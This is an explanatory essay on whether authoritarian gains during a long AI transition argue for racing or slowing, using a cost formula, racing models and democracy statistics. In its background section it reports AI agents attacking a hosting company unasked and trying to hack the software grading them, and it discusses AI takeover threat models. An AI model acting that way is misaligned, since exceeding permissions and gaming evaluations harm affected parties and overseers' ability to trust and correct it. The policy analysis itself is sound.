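# Authoritarian and democratic power during a long AI transition, and whether it favours going fast or slow

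## The question and the terms it uses

A slowdown of AI development is a deliberate effort to make the most advanced AI systems improve more slowly than they otherwise would, usually so that work on safety can keep up. Calls for one became common in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development in case it ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Much of the argument since then has been about China. With a slowdown, the transition to far more powerful AI could take a decade or longer, which would make it a long transition. The relative strength of authoritarian and democratic states can change a good deal in that time, and people disagree about whether this is a reason to hurry or to take longer.

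### Frontier AI and where it may lead

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. In late 2026 it comes from a few companies, with the American firms Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the rest. Compute is the stock of chips and data centres that developers use to train and run such systems. It matters politically because chips, unlike ideas, are physical goods, so a government can count them or block their export. Since 2022 the United States has kept its most advanced chips from China.

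Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. The word now causes some confusion because President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares two official texts from September about the same talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called an "AI Dialogue".

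An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Human researchers still set much of the pace. If AI systems took over most of their work, each improved system would help build the next one faster, and progress that used to take years might take months. Developers call this process recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it is starting to happen across the industry and is the main reason AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. It is still unclear whether the process would keep accelerating or run short of compute.

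Advocates of a slowdown mostly fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and humans cannot correct them. They point to an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to hack the software grading their performance. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This is his informed judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it.

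### Two kinds of slowdown

Proposals differ in how much they would slow AI development. A pause stops the training of more capable models. "Pacing", the word that Amodei and the July signatories prefer, lets training continue at a rate that safety work can match. Both count as slowdowns. A rule that companies must test finished models for some months before public release is not a slowdown, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, draws this distinction. American export controls on chips are not a slowdown either, because they hold back Chinese developers, who are behind, without limiting progress at the frontier.

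Whom the limits bind matters at least as much for the balance of power. A democratic state is one where voters choose their rulers, and can remove them, through free and fair multiparty elections. In an authoritarian state, no such election can remove the rulers. A democracies-only slowdown binds developers in democratic states but not those in authoritarian states, which in practice means that American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not. A joint programme is a slowdown in which rival states, above all the United States and China, accept the same verified limits.

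A democracies-only slowdown and a joint programme both give more time for safety, but they affect the balance of power (the relative ability of the two groups of states to get their way by force, wealth or influence) differently. A democracies-only slowdown first affects the AI lead, the time by which one side's best systems are ahead of the other's. ChinaTalk puts the American lead at about six or seven months, and a slowdown that binds only Americans may use up some of it. Under a joint programme the lead need not shrink much, since both sides keep to the same limits. But ten years is long enough for industries, populations and armed forces to change, and these would matter more if superintelligence had not yet arrived.

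The balance of power also shifts if nobody slows down. A fast race could give one country an advantage that no other can counter, and that country might not be a democracy. The race could also end with humans losing control of AI, in which case it may hardly matter which states lead. The question is therefore whether authoritarian states would do better in a long transition than in a short one.

### Who holds which position

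The Trump administration holds that the United States should not slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States in the AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his reason applies only to a slowdown by democracies alone. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report in favour of talks from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes him and notes that Chinese cooperation might change his conclusion. Trump's objection is broader. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that "whoever wins AI wins". In November he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',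 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That seems to rule out a joint programme as well.

The belief that democracies must build powerful AI first is almost a decade old. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it from the alarm over China's 2017 AI plan, through a national commission's report in 2021 and the chip controls of 2022, to two essays published in 2024. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that allied countries build AI quickly and deny their rivals chips. In "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the free world was at stake. Anthropic made the case again in May 2026. Transformer documents that many of the people who spread the argument stood to profit from it, which is a good reason to check the argument carefully but does not show that it is wrong.

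Amodei still believes that democracies must lead, and he builds his three-step proposal for pacing around that belief. First, outside evaluators get employee-like access to every frontier company. Second, companies in democratic countries agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step amounts to a democracies-only slowdown, and Amodei writes that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in a reply by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI). If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects pull ahead. He therefore wants tighter chip controls and better security at AI companies, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. According to Kumari's summary, he would accept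 an agreement with China only if both sides could verify it well, or if it were so narrow that cheating could not bring an existential military advantage.

Qian exposed a weakness in this condition by asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that more is always better. Without a number, the condition can delay a slowdown indefinitely. Others think America's existing lead is enough. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that pacing looks feasible because the real American advantage is in compute, not a few months of research. ChinaTalk's December article concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead.

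The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, recommends a slowdown built around a deal with China. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries moving slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. The group does not think everything else depends on the deal, and its *How to pace the US frontier* calls domestic pacing "quite valuable despite the threat of China". It differs with Amodei mainly over a broad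 agreement to slow down, which Plan A requires and which he considers the hardest thing to get from Beijing.

US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

Chinese official media have treated Amodei's proposal as containment. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes the passage in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing's reading is understandable, since Amodei asks for both pacing and tighter chip controls. But China has not refused to discuss limits. Just before the September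 talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two principles for them, which the Center for American Progress reproduces. The two sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has also called for AI to stay under human control. The think tank, inferring Chinese leaders' views from outside, suggests a self-interested motive for this, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule, and Beijing probably thinks an American laboratory is the most likely source of one.

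A simple model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute helps to locate these disagreements. It has two players, and the outcome depends on four quantities: the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in the New Indian Express, describes four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei plans for the last of these, so he favours export controls. Plan A makes more sense if the problem is fear of cheating, which verification can ease. If, as Trump says, "whoever wins AI wins", the winner's advantage is as large as it can be, which leaves the least room for agreement. Against Amodei, the columnist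 argues that in the model a laggard stops sprinting when its fear of catastrophe grows, not when its chip supply falls. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that Chinese leaders' beliefs about loss of control may matter as much as their supply of chips.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has adopted a slowdown. The closest thing in the United States is an unpublished arrangement that lets the administration influence when American companies release their models. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Critics of a democracies-only slowdown fear this kind of imbalance, though the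 arrangement delays releases and doesn't restrict development.

Companies have also taken some steps. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Any bill would go to a changed Congress, because Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

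The US and Chinese governments have held talks on AI, but on narrower matters than speed. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they set up the AI dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, with the next exchange due in November. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the purpose was to prevent misunderstandings and compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by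 the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control.

None of these commitments limits how fast either country may develop AI. The United States also kept trying to widen its lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main issue left over from Shenzhen is tariffs.

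## Setting up the comparison between fast and slow

Whether a shift of power towards authoritarian states is a reason to hurry depends on what else changes if the transition takes longer. Extra years may make loss of control less likely and authoritarian dominance more likely, and they may raise or lower the risk of war. A simple formula for overall harm puts these changes on one scale. It is crude, and nobody knows its inputs well, but it helps to show which input people disagree about.

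### The cost formula

Let T be the number of years from now until superintelligence arrives. The formula has three bad outcomes:

- L(T) is the probability of loss of control.
- A(T) is the probability of authoritarian dominance, in which humans keep control of AI but an authoritarian state gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others).
- W(T) is the probability of a great-power war that leads to neither of the other two.

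These definitions make the outcomes mutually exclusive, so no future is counted twice. A war that ends with one authoritarian state ruling the rest counts only under A. The formula therefore leaves out the deaths in that war, which is one of its simplifications.

The expected cost of a transition of T years is

C(T) = L(T) + r × A(T) + w × W(T)

Loss of control has a badness of 1, and the weights r and w are how bad authoritarian dominance and war are compared with it. Someone with r = 0.5 is indifferent between a 10% chance of loss of control and a 20% chance of authoritarian dominance. All other futures have a badness of 0, including those where democracies lead and those where nobody dominates.

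Going one year slower is worth it if

fall in L > r × (rise in A) + w × (rise in W) + d

where d is the cost of getting the benefits of superintelligence a year later. Suppose a year of slowness cuts L by 2 percentage points and raises A by 1, with W unchanged. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.1 points, the gain is 2 and the cost is 0.6, so the year is worth taking. If W falls, that counts in favour of slowness too.

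Joe Carlsmith's essay on "capability restraint", his term for slowing or steering AI development, offers a way to estimate d. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival when it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points a year. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, it must lower that risk by about 1 point a year. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours a few years of delay at most. He counts only people now alive and assumes a yearly death risk of 2.5%, which Carlsmith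 considers too high.

His 0.1% includes nuclear war, so anyone who also counts war under W should take it out of d.

The test depends mainly on how fast L falls, and much less on its starting level. Even if the initial risk were 99%, a year of delay that did nothing to reduce it would not be worthwhile. Safety researchers will probably do the easiest useful work first, so the early years of a slowdown should help most, and the right policy could be to go slowly for five years and then stop waiting. But if safety work reduces risk only after several years, the year-by-year test can mislead, and it is better to compare whole paths. L(T) also has to include the chance that a slowdown breaks down halfway and the race resumes.

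All three probabilities depend on who slows down. A slowdown by democracies alone lowers L by less than a joint slowdown of the same length, and it probably raises A by more. The two cases therefore need separate calculations, and an argument that settles one may have little bearing on the other.

### Errors in making the comparison

A fast race would not preserve today's balance of power, so a slow transition should be compared with a fast race rather than with today. A long transition might use up the American lead, but slowness is responsible only for the added risk relative to a fast race. If China had a 15% chance of coming to dominate after a fast race and a 20% chance after a slow transition, slowness would add 5 points to A, not 20.

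Supporters of a slowdown can make the same mistake in reverse, by comparing a dangerous race with a pause during which politics doesn't change. Carlsmith says in a footnote that technical safety research is unlikely to go backwards during a pause, but that power can easily become more concentrated.

Not every change in shares of wealth, compute or military spending is decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to advance too quickly for rivals to keep up or interfere in time, and the new systems would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If capability grows gradually, rivals can run their own projects and stay roughly level.

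Experts disagree about whether these conditions will hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which AI takes over AI research, a small lead keeps growing, and the leader can eventually disarm everyone else easily. It also describes a "replacement doctrine", in which AI does much of the work that people do now but gives no state the means to overpower all the others. If the replacement doctrine is right, A is small on every path, and a rise in China's share of the world economy is an ordinary geopolitical loss. Such losses still matter, for example to Taiwan, and one could add a separate term for them, but its weight should be small compared with that of world domination.

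People also forget to ask whether an outcome can be reversed. Thirty years of foreign dictatorship would be terrible, but permanent dictatorship would be far worse, and r has to average over both. If half of the outcomes under A were permanent, and someone gave those a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1, r would be 0.45. Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died and because soldiers and officials stopped obeying. Advanced AI could weaken the second check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. But Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that wins the race may not stay stable internally, so even a decisive lead does not guarantee lock-in, a political outcome that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

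Reversibility is also a reason to go slow. Governments can end a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody may be able to withdraw a superintelligence that has escaped control. This reason is weaker if the slowdown makes democracies lose a lead that they can't win back.

### How bad authoritarian dominance would be

Views on r vary widely. When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, his statement implies an r close to zero. Katzke and Futerman quote it as an extreme position and contrast it with the view of a state that cares above all about its own survival, for which r = 1.

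In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead, which leads either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. If the whole 20% were a chance of Chinese dominance, going ahead would be better only if r were above 0.5, so two people who agree on every probability but disagree about r can want opposite policies.

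Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, leans towards an even higher weight, at least for rule by one person. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a world seized by AI with one seized by a person or small group using AI. He argues that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution and ordinary life often reward human selfishness. He adds that someone who would seize the world is probably worse than the average person and may be vengeful or sadistic, and that a human ruler is more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes.

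Davidson also gives strong reasons to think AI takeover could be worse than human takeover. If AI has taken over, its training must have failed in some important way, so the kindness of today's systems is weak evidence about how that AI would behave. Future systems will also learn more from automated tasks that reward success and less from feedback that rewards decency. And a dictator with secure power and unlimited wealth has less reason to mistreat people. Davidson calls the piece a rough note and has limited confidence in it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalls that several people there had previously considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation.

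Davidson's comparison doesn't give r directly, because authoritarian dominance includes milder cases than one person owning the world, and these lower its average severity. He also expects an AI that takes over to have goals that humans would recognise and to create a good deal of value by human standards. Someone who expects loss of control to mean extinction, with nothing of value afterwards, should set r lower than he would.

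*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different argument for a high weight. It argues that a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might give most beings a reasonable life but still miss the far greater value that continued moral progress would have brought. It cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, as evidence that the obstacle is the system of government. If that is correct, a later change of government could remove the obstacle, so the argument supports a high r only for dominance that is locked in.

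Permanent rule by a single dictator could deserve a weight near 1, or perhaps higher. But A covers many futures that are less extreme or less permanent, so an average r somewhat below 1 seems more reasonable. Compton's near-zero weight is hard to defend unless one is sure people would eventually become free.

### How the weight affects the race

Governments act on their own views of r, and this can change L. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and a team that cuts safety is more likely to finish first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e, called enmity, plays the same part as r. At e = 1, a rival's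 success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each then chooses

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 leads to complete safety, while an enmity of 1 leads to disaster half the time. Real governments won't follow the equation, but the direction of the effect is plausible. If Washington and Beijing each convince themselves that the other's victory would be as bad as extinction, both will accept more risk of extinction.

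Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries each decide whether to rush to build superintelligence. If only your country rushes, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise you shape the world order. If your rival builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise your rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two. He concludes that each country may want to go slowly as long as the other does. This makes the situation more like a stag hunt, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

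The weight r determines which game you and your rival are playing. Suppose the in-between order is half as bad for you as your rival's order. If your rival holds back, your expected loss is 0.5 if you rush and 0.1 + 0.45r if you also hold back. Holding back is better only if r is below about 0.9.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion under the name "trust dilemma". Theirs still holds when r = 1, because they assume that mutual restraint leaves neither state at the other's mercy. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. Even governments that dread each other can prefer a joint programme to racing if it keeps them roughly level, but a high r makes racing more attractive to a side that expects to fall behind under the programme. Both arguments also depend on each government believing in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government which doesn't fear loss of control may rush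 whatever the other does.

### How much it matters who leads

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson worries that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would leave China much better placed than now if the deal collapsed and a race began. The plan would let China nearly catch up in compute and would make new algorithms public. Davidson thinks that if China gained a decisive strategic advantage, the result would probably be "a single global dictator", the worst case for anyone concerned about extreme concentration of power.

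This claim combines a judgement about China's government with one about its foreign policy. The first is fairly strong. Xi Jinping already holds great personal power, and no independent court or legislature could stop him or a successor from using superintelligence to get more. It is less clear that this power would extend worldwide. *China Derangement Syndrome*, an online essay, objects that China has never attacked a country it does not border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government, and that it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But Mao's government armed communist insurgents in Burma and elsewhere in South-East Asia. More importantly, China has never had the power to rule the world easily, so its past restraint is weak evidence about what it would do with that power. Still, the essay gives a reason to treat a global dictatorship as one possible result of Chinese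 dominance rather than assume it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a broader case for democratic leadership, arguing that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. A government could also field a new military capability within weeks. Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly because a close race would push companies to release models without enough safety testing.

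Several of these points are good, but they belong in different parts of the formula. A government doesn't need to lead in AI to repress its own people. China has already used facial recognition and biometric data against people in Xinjiang, and near-frontier models would let it do more on either the fast or the slow path. That harm affects the comparison only to the extent that it differs between the two. The point about safety testing concerns L, as does Anthropic's evidence that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* separates what American and Chinese leaders would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them from whether their developers could build one that did. Poor safety practice already counts towards L, so treating it as a reason for a high r would count it twice.

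Anthropic also says that the competition will be ongoing, with no finish line. If so, a Chinese lead in 2028 might be reversible, which is a reason for a lower r. Anthropic's stronger claims, about democracies anchoring the world order through the transition, fit better with a lead that keeps growing.

Katzke and Futerman make another argument against racing, that it threatens democracy within the United States. They accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But that owner would be a company, a project leader or some part of the national security establishment, and it would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the United States that the country had over its rivals. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Racing makes this worse because it requires speed and secrecy,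 which leave little room for public oversight. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post on LessWrong, likewise notes that people fear AI-driven surveillance and coercion from both the US and Chinese governments.

If an American monopoly ended free elections, the United States would be an authoritarian state, so that outcome would count towards A. The argument therefore raises A on the fast path and does not change r. Suppose a fast race stays under human control, and America has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%. If an American victory always preserved democracy, A would be 20%. If it ended democracy a quarter of the time, A would be 40%, and a long transition would look better.

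The weak point is the size of that fraction, because Katzke and Futerman think democracy would probably not survive but do not estimate the probability. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy. The comparison is imperfect, since superintelligence might replace police officers and civil servants and nuclear weapons cannot. Still, a country that starts with courts, elections and a free press has some chance of keeping them, and one-party rule offers no such starting point. So who leads matters, but less than the case for racing assumes. The argument also depends on a monopoly. If several companies and countries had comparable systems, there would be less danger to American democracy and less reason to race.

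Carlsmith argues that one of the main ways a slowdown could do more harm than good is by causing democracies to lose ground to authoritarian states. This could happen if democracies regulate AI and authoritarian states don't, if an international agreement gives the followers time to catch up, or if safety checks force the leader to share technical secrets. He notes that an agreement could, in principle, freeze everyone in place. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off, and suggests two possible reasons. They may believe that permanent authoritarianism could not be remotely as bad as extinction, which makes r tiny, or that probably nobody will be able to control superintelligence, which makes A tiny on every path. He doubts that either belief justifies ignoring the problem, but he does not try to weigh permanent authoritarianism against loss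 of control. His essay therefore supports an r above zero but gives little basis for estimating its size.

When it comes to slowing down, he worries more that the effort to restrain AI would itself concentrate power, either in a single international project or in one dominant country, even a democratic one, that enforces the rules on everyone else.

Davidson fears Chinese dominance as much as any of these writers, but he is still sympathetic to Plan A because he thinks it lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of a Chinese decisive advantage. Leaving aside war and the downsides of delay, going slow is worth it with r = 1 whenever L falls by more than A rises. With r = 2, L has to fall by more than twice the rise in A. To justify hurrying, one therefore has to show not only that r is high but also that a longer transition would raise the probability of authoritarian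 dominance by a comparable amount. That depends on how AI, economic growth, military strength and control of information would change the balance between authoritarian and democratic power.

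## Counting the two sides and how states change sides

To judge whether authoritarian states gain ground during a long transition, we need to know which states are authoritarian and how strong they are now. The most widely used list comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks country experts, usually five or more per question, to score features such as press censorship and election violence, and combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1.

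### Which states are democracies

The project's Electoral Democracy Index covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and the freedom of parties, media and civil society. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive by courts and the legislature, and equal civil liberties. A scheme called Regimes of the World uses these data to sort states into four types:

- A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam are examples.
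- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or people lack the freedom to speak and organise. Russia, Türkiye and India are in this group.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and a satisfactory level of those freedoms, as in Brazil and Poland.
- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, as in Germany, Japan and Taiwan.

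The line between authoritarian and democratic states falls between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Only 31 of the democracies are liberal. Democracies have 26% of the world's population, down from 50% in 2005, and autocracies have 74%.

The population figures depend heavily on India, which has about 18% of the world's people. If India counted as a democracy, the democratic share would be about 44%. Its classification is open to reasonable disagreement, since voters took away the governing party's majority in 2024 and some other rating organisations still call the country a flawed democracy. Mexico and Indonesia are even closer to the line. They are among 21 states that could fall on either side within the margin of error, so the true number of democracies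 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Four of the project's five principal investigators criticise the report in a commentary at the back of it. They stand by the data but think the cut-offs between regime types are arbitrary and some of the report's language is inflated. They also point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score between 2024 and 2025.

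According to V-Dem, the United States is now an electoral democracy, having lost the liberal rating it had held for over 50 years. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year drop in American history, and it now ranks 51st in the world. Its electoral democracy score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. The country is still clearly on the democratic side, since the main threshold for counting as a democracy is 0.5 on the electoral index and V-Dem's low estimate for the United States is 0.69.

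Most of the damage was to press freedom and Congress's oversight of the president. Experts score elections only in election years, so the 2025 rating still relies on the 2024 elections. The November 2026 midterms will count in the next edition.

### Adding up their strength

The number of states on each side is a poor measure of power, because Malta counts as much as the United States. The table gives each side's share of four things that matter more.

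| Share of world total, 2025 | Democracies | Autocracies | United States alone | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 26% | 74% | 4% | 19% |
| Output at market prices | about 65% | about 35% | 26% | 19% |
| Output at purchasing power | about 48% | about 52% | 15% | 23% |
| Military spending | 60–65% | 35–40% | 33% | 18% |

The output figures are rough sums of the International Monetary Fund's national estimates and could be off by two or three percentage points. Figures at market prices convert each country's output into dollars at the exchange rate, and better indicate what a state can buy abroad, such as advanced chips. Figures at purchasing power adjust for a dollar buying more in China or India than in America, and better indicate what a state can get from its own workers. Democracies produce nearly twice as much as autocracies at market prices, but slightly less than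 autocracies at purchasing power. Moving India to the democratic side would give democracies a majority on both measures.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending at $2,887 billion, of which the United States, China and Russia spent $1,480 billion. Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026) gives the American figure as $954 billion, which leaves $526 billion for China and Russia. The 29 European members of NATO spent $559 billion, according to European Pravda's *SIPRI* (2026). Two of them, Hungary and Albania, are autocracies by the Gothenburg classification, but they spend little. The United States and its European allies account for about 52% of the world total, and Japan, South Korea, Israel, Canada, Australia, Taiwan and the remaining democracies bring the democratic share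 to somewhere between 60% and 65%. These sums use market exchange rates, so they understate what China gets for its money.

These totals treat each group as if it acted together, but neither does. Ukraine is an electoral autocracy in the 2025 ratings, so its large war budget counts on the same side as Russia's. India is also on the autocratic side, and its $92.1 billion military budget is the fifth-largest in the world according to Northeast Herald (2026), but it has a disputed border with China where soldiers from both countries died in 2020. The autocratic side also includes Türkiye, which is in NATO, the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and several Gulf monarchies that host American forces. Brazil and South Africa are democracies, but they belong to the BRICS group with China and Russia, and neither is likely to join an American effort to contain China.

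To judge the risk of authoritarian dominance, it is better to compare the states that could plausibly gain a decisive strategic advantage, along with the allies that would help them. China and Russia have about 19% of world output at market prices, while the United States and its treaty allies have close to 60%. This comparison favours the democratic side much more than the count of 87 against 92 does, but it depends on the alliances surviving for ten years or more and on the United States remaining a democracy.

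### How quickly states change type

The balance can shift without any state growing or shrinking, because democracies fail and autocracies democratise. Two rates are enough for a simple model. Let f be the share of democracies that fail each year, g the share of autocracies that become democratic, and D the share of states that are democracies. Then

D next year = (1 − f) × D + g × (1 − D)

Suppose f is 2%, g is 1%, and D starts at 60%. In the first year democracies lose 1.2 percentage points (2% of 60) and gain 0.4 (1% of 40), which leaves them with 59.2%. Their share falls to about 53% after ten years and about 48% after twenty. If the rates never changed, it would settle at g / (f + g), or one third.

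Yearly failure and democratisation rates are hard to find, but two other figures help to estimate them. The first is the net change. Nord and colleagues report that the number of democracies fell from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, or from about 53% of states to just under 49%. A yearly failure rate of 2% and a democratisation rate of 1% would produce almost exactly this fall, but so would 1% failure with no democratisation, or 3% failure with about 2% democratisation.

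The total number of changes narrows down the plausible rates. Our World in Data (2026) describes a dataset of 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a country became substantially more or less democratic. About 32% of them ended in a change of regime type, which is roughly 218 changes in 120 years, or 1.8 a year. The data cover between 100 and 180 countries depending on the year, so between 1% and 2% of countries changed type in an average year, counting both directions. Rates of 2% and 1% imply about 1.5%, in the middle of this range, while the two alternatives fall outside it. The match is partly luck, since a century-long average may not describe the present, but the example's rates look like a fair summary of recent experience.

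The starting point should change. At the same rates, the democratic share of states would fall from today's 49% to about 45% after ten years, a net loss of around seven democracies. The other pairs of rates give between 44% and 46%, so the choice of pair makes little difference over a decade. The principal investigators warn in their commentary that people often extrapolate current trends too far, and seven states out of 179 is a small change in any case. Some of that change would also happen on the fast path, over fewer years.

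### Why one country outweighs the count

The model treats all states alike, but most switches between democracy and autocracy barely affect the balance of power. Eight countries are now democratising after a period of stability, and together they have about 40 million people, fewer than Spain. If the United States became an autocracy, democracies' share of world output at market prices would fall from about 65% to 39%, and their share of military spending would roughly halve. Most of the world's AI compute would also change sides, since American companies own it. No plausible number of new democracies elsewhere would make up for this.

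So the failure rate that matters is the American one. At 2% a year, the chance of failure within ten years would be 18%; at 1%, about 10%. The rate could be lower, because rich and long-established democracies have rarely failed. It could also be higher, because the United States is one of 44 countries that Nord and colleagues class as autocratising, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of the 28 that began as democracies. Ten years is long enough for a democracy to fail. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010 and an electoral autocracy by 2018, and the American democracy score fell as far in one year of Trump's second presidency as Hungary's did in over four.

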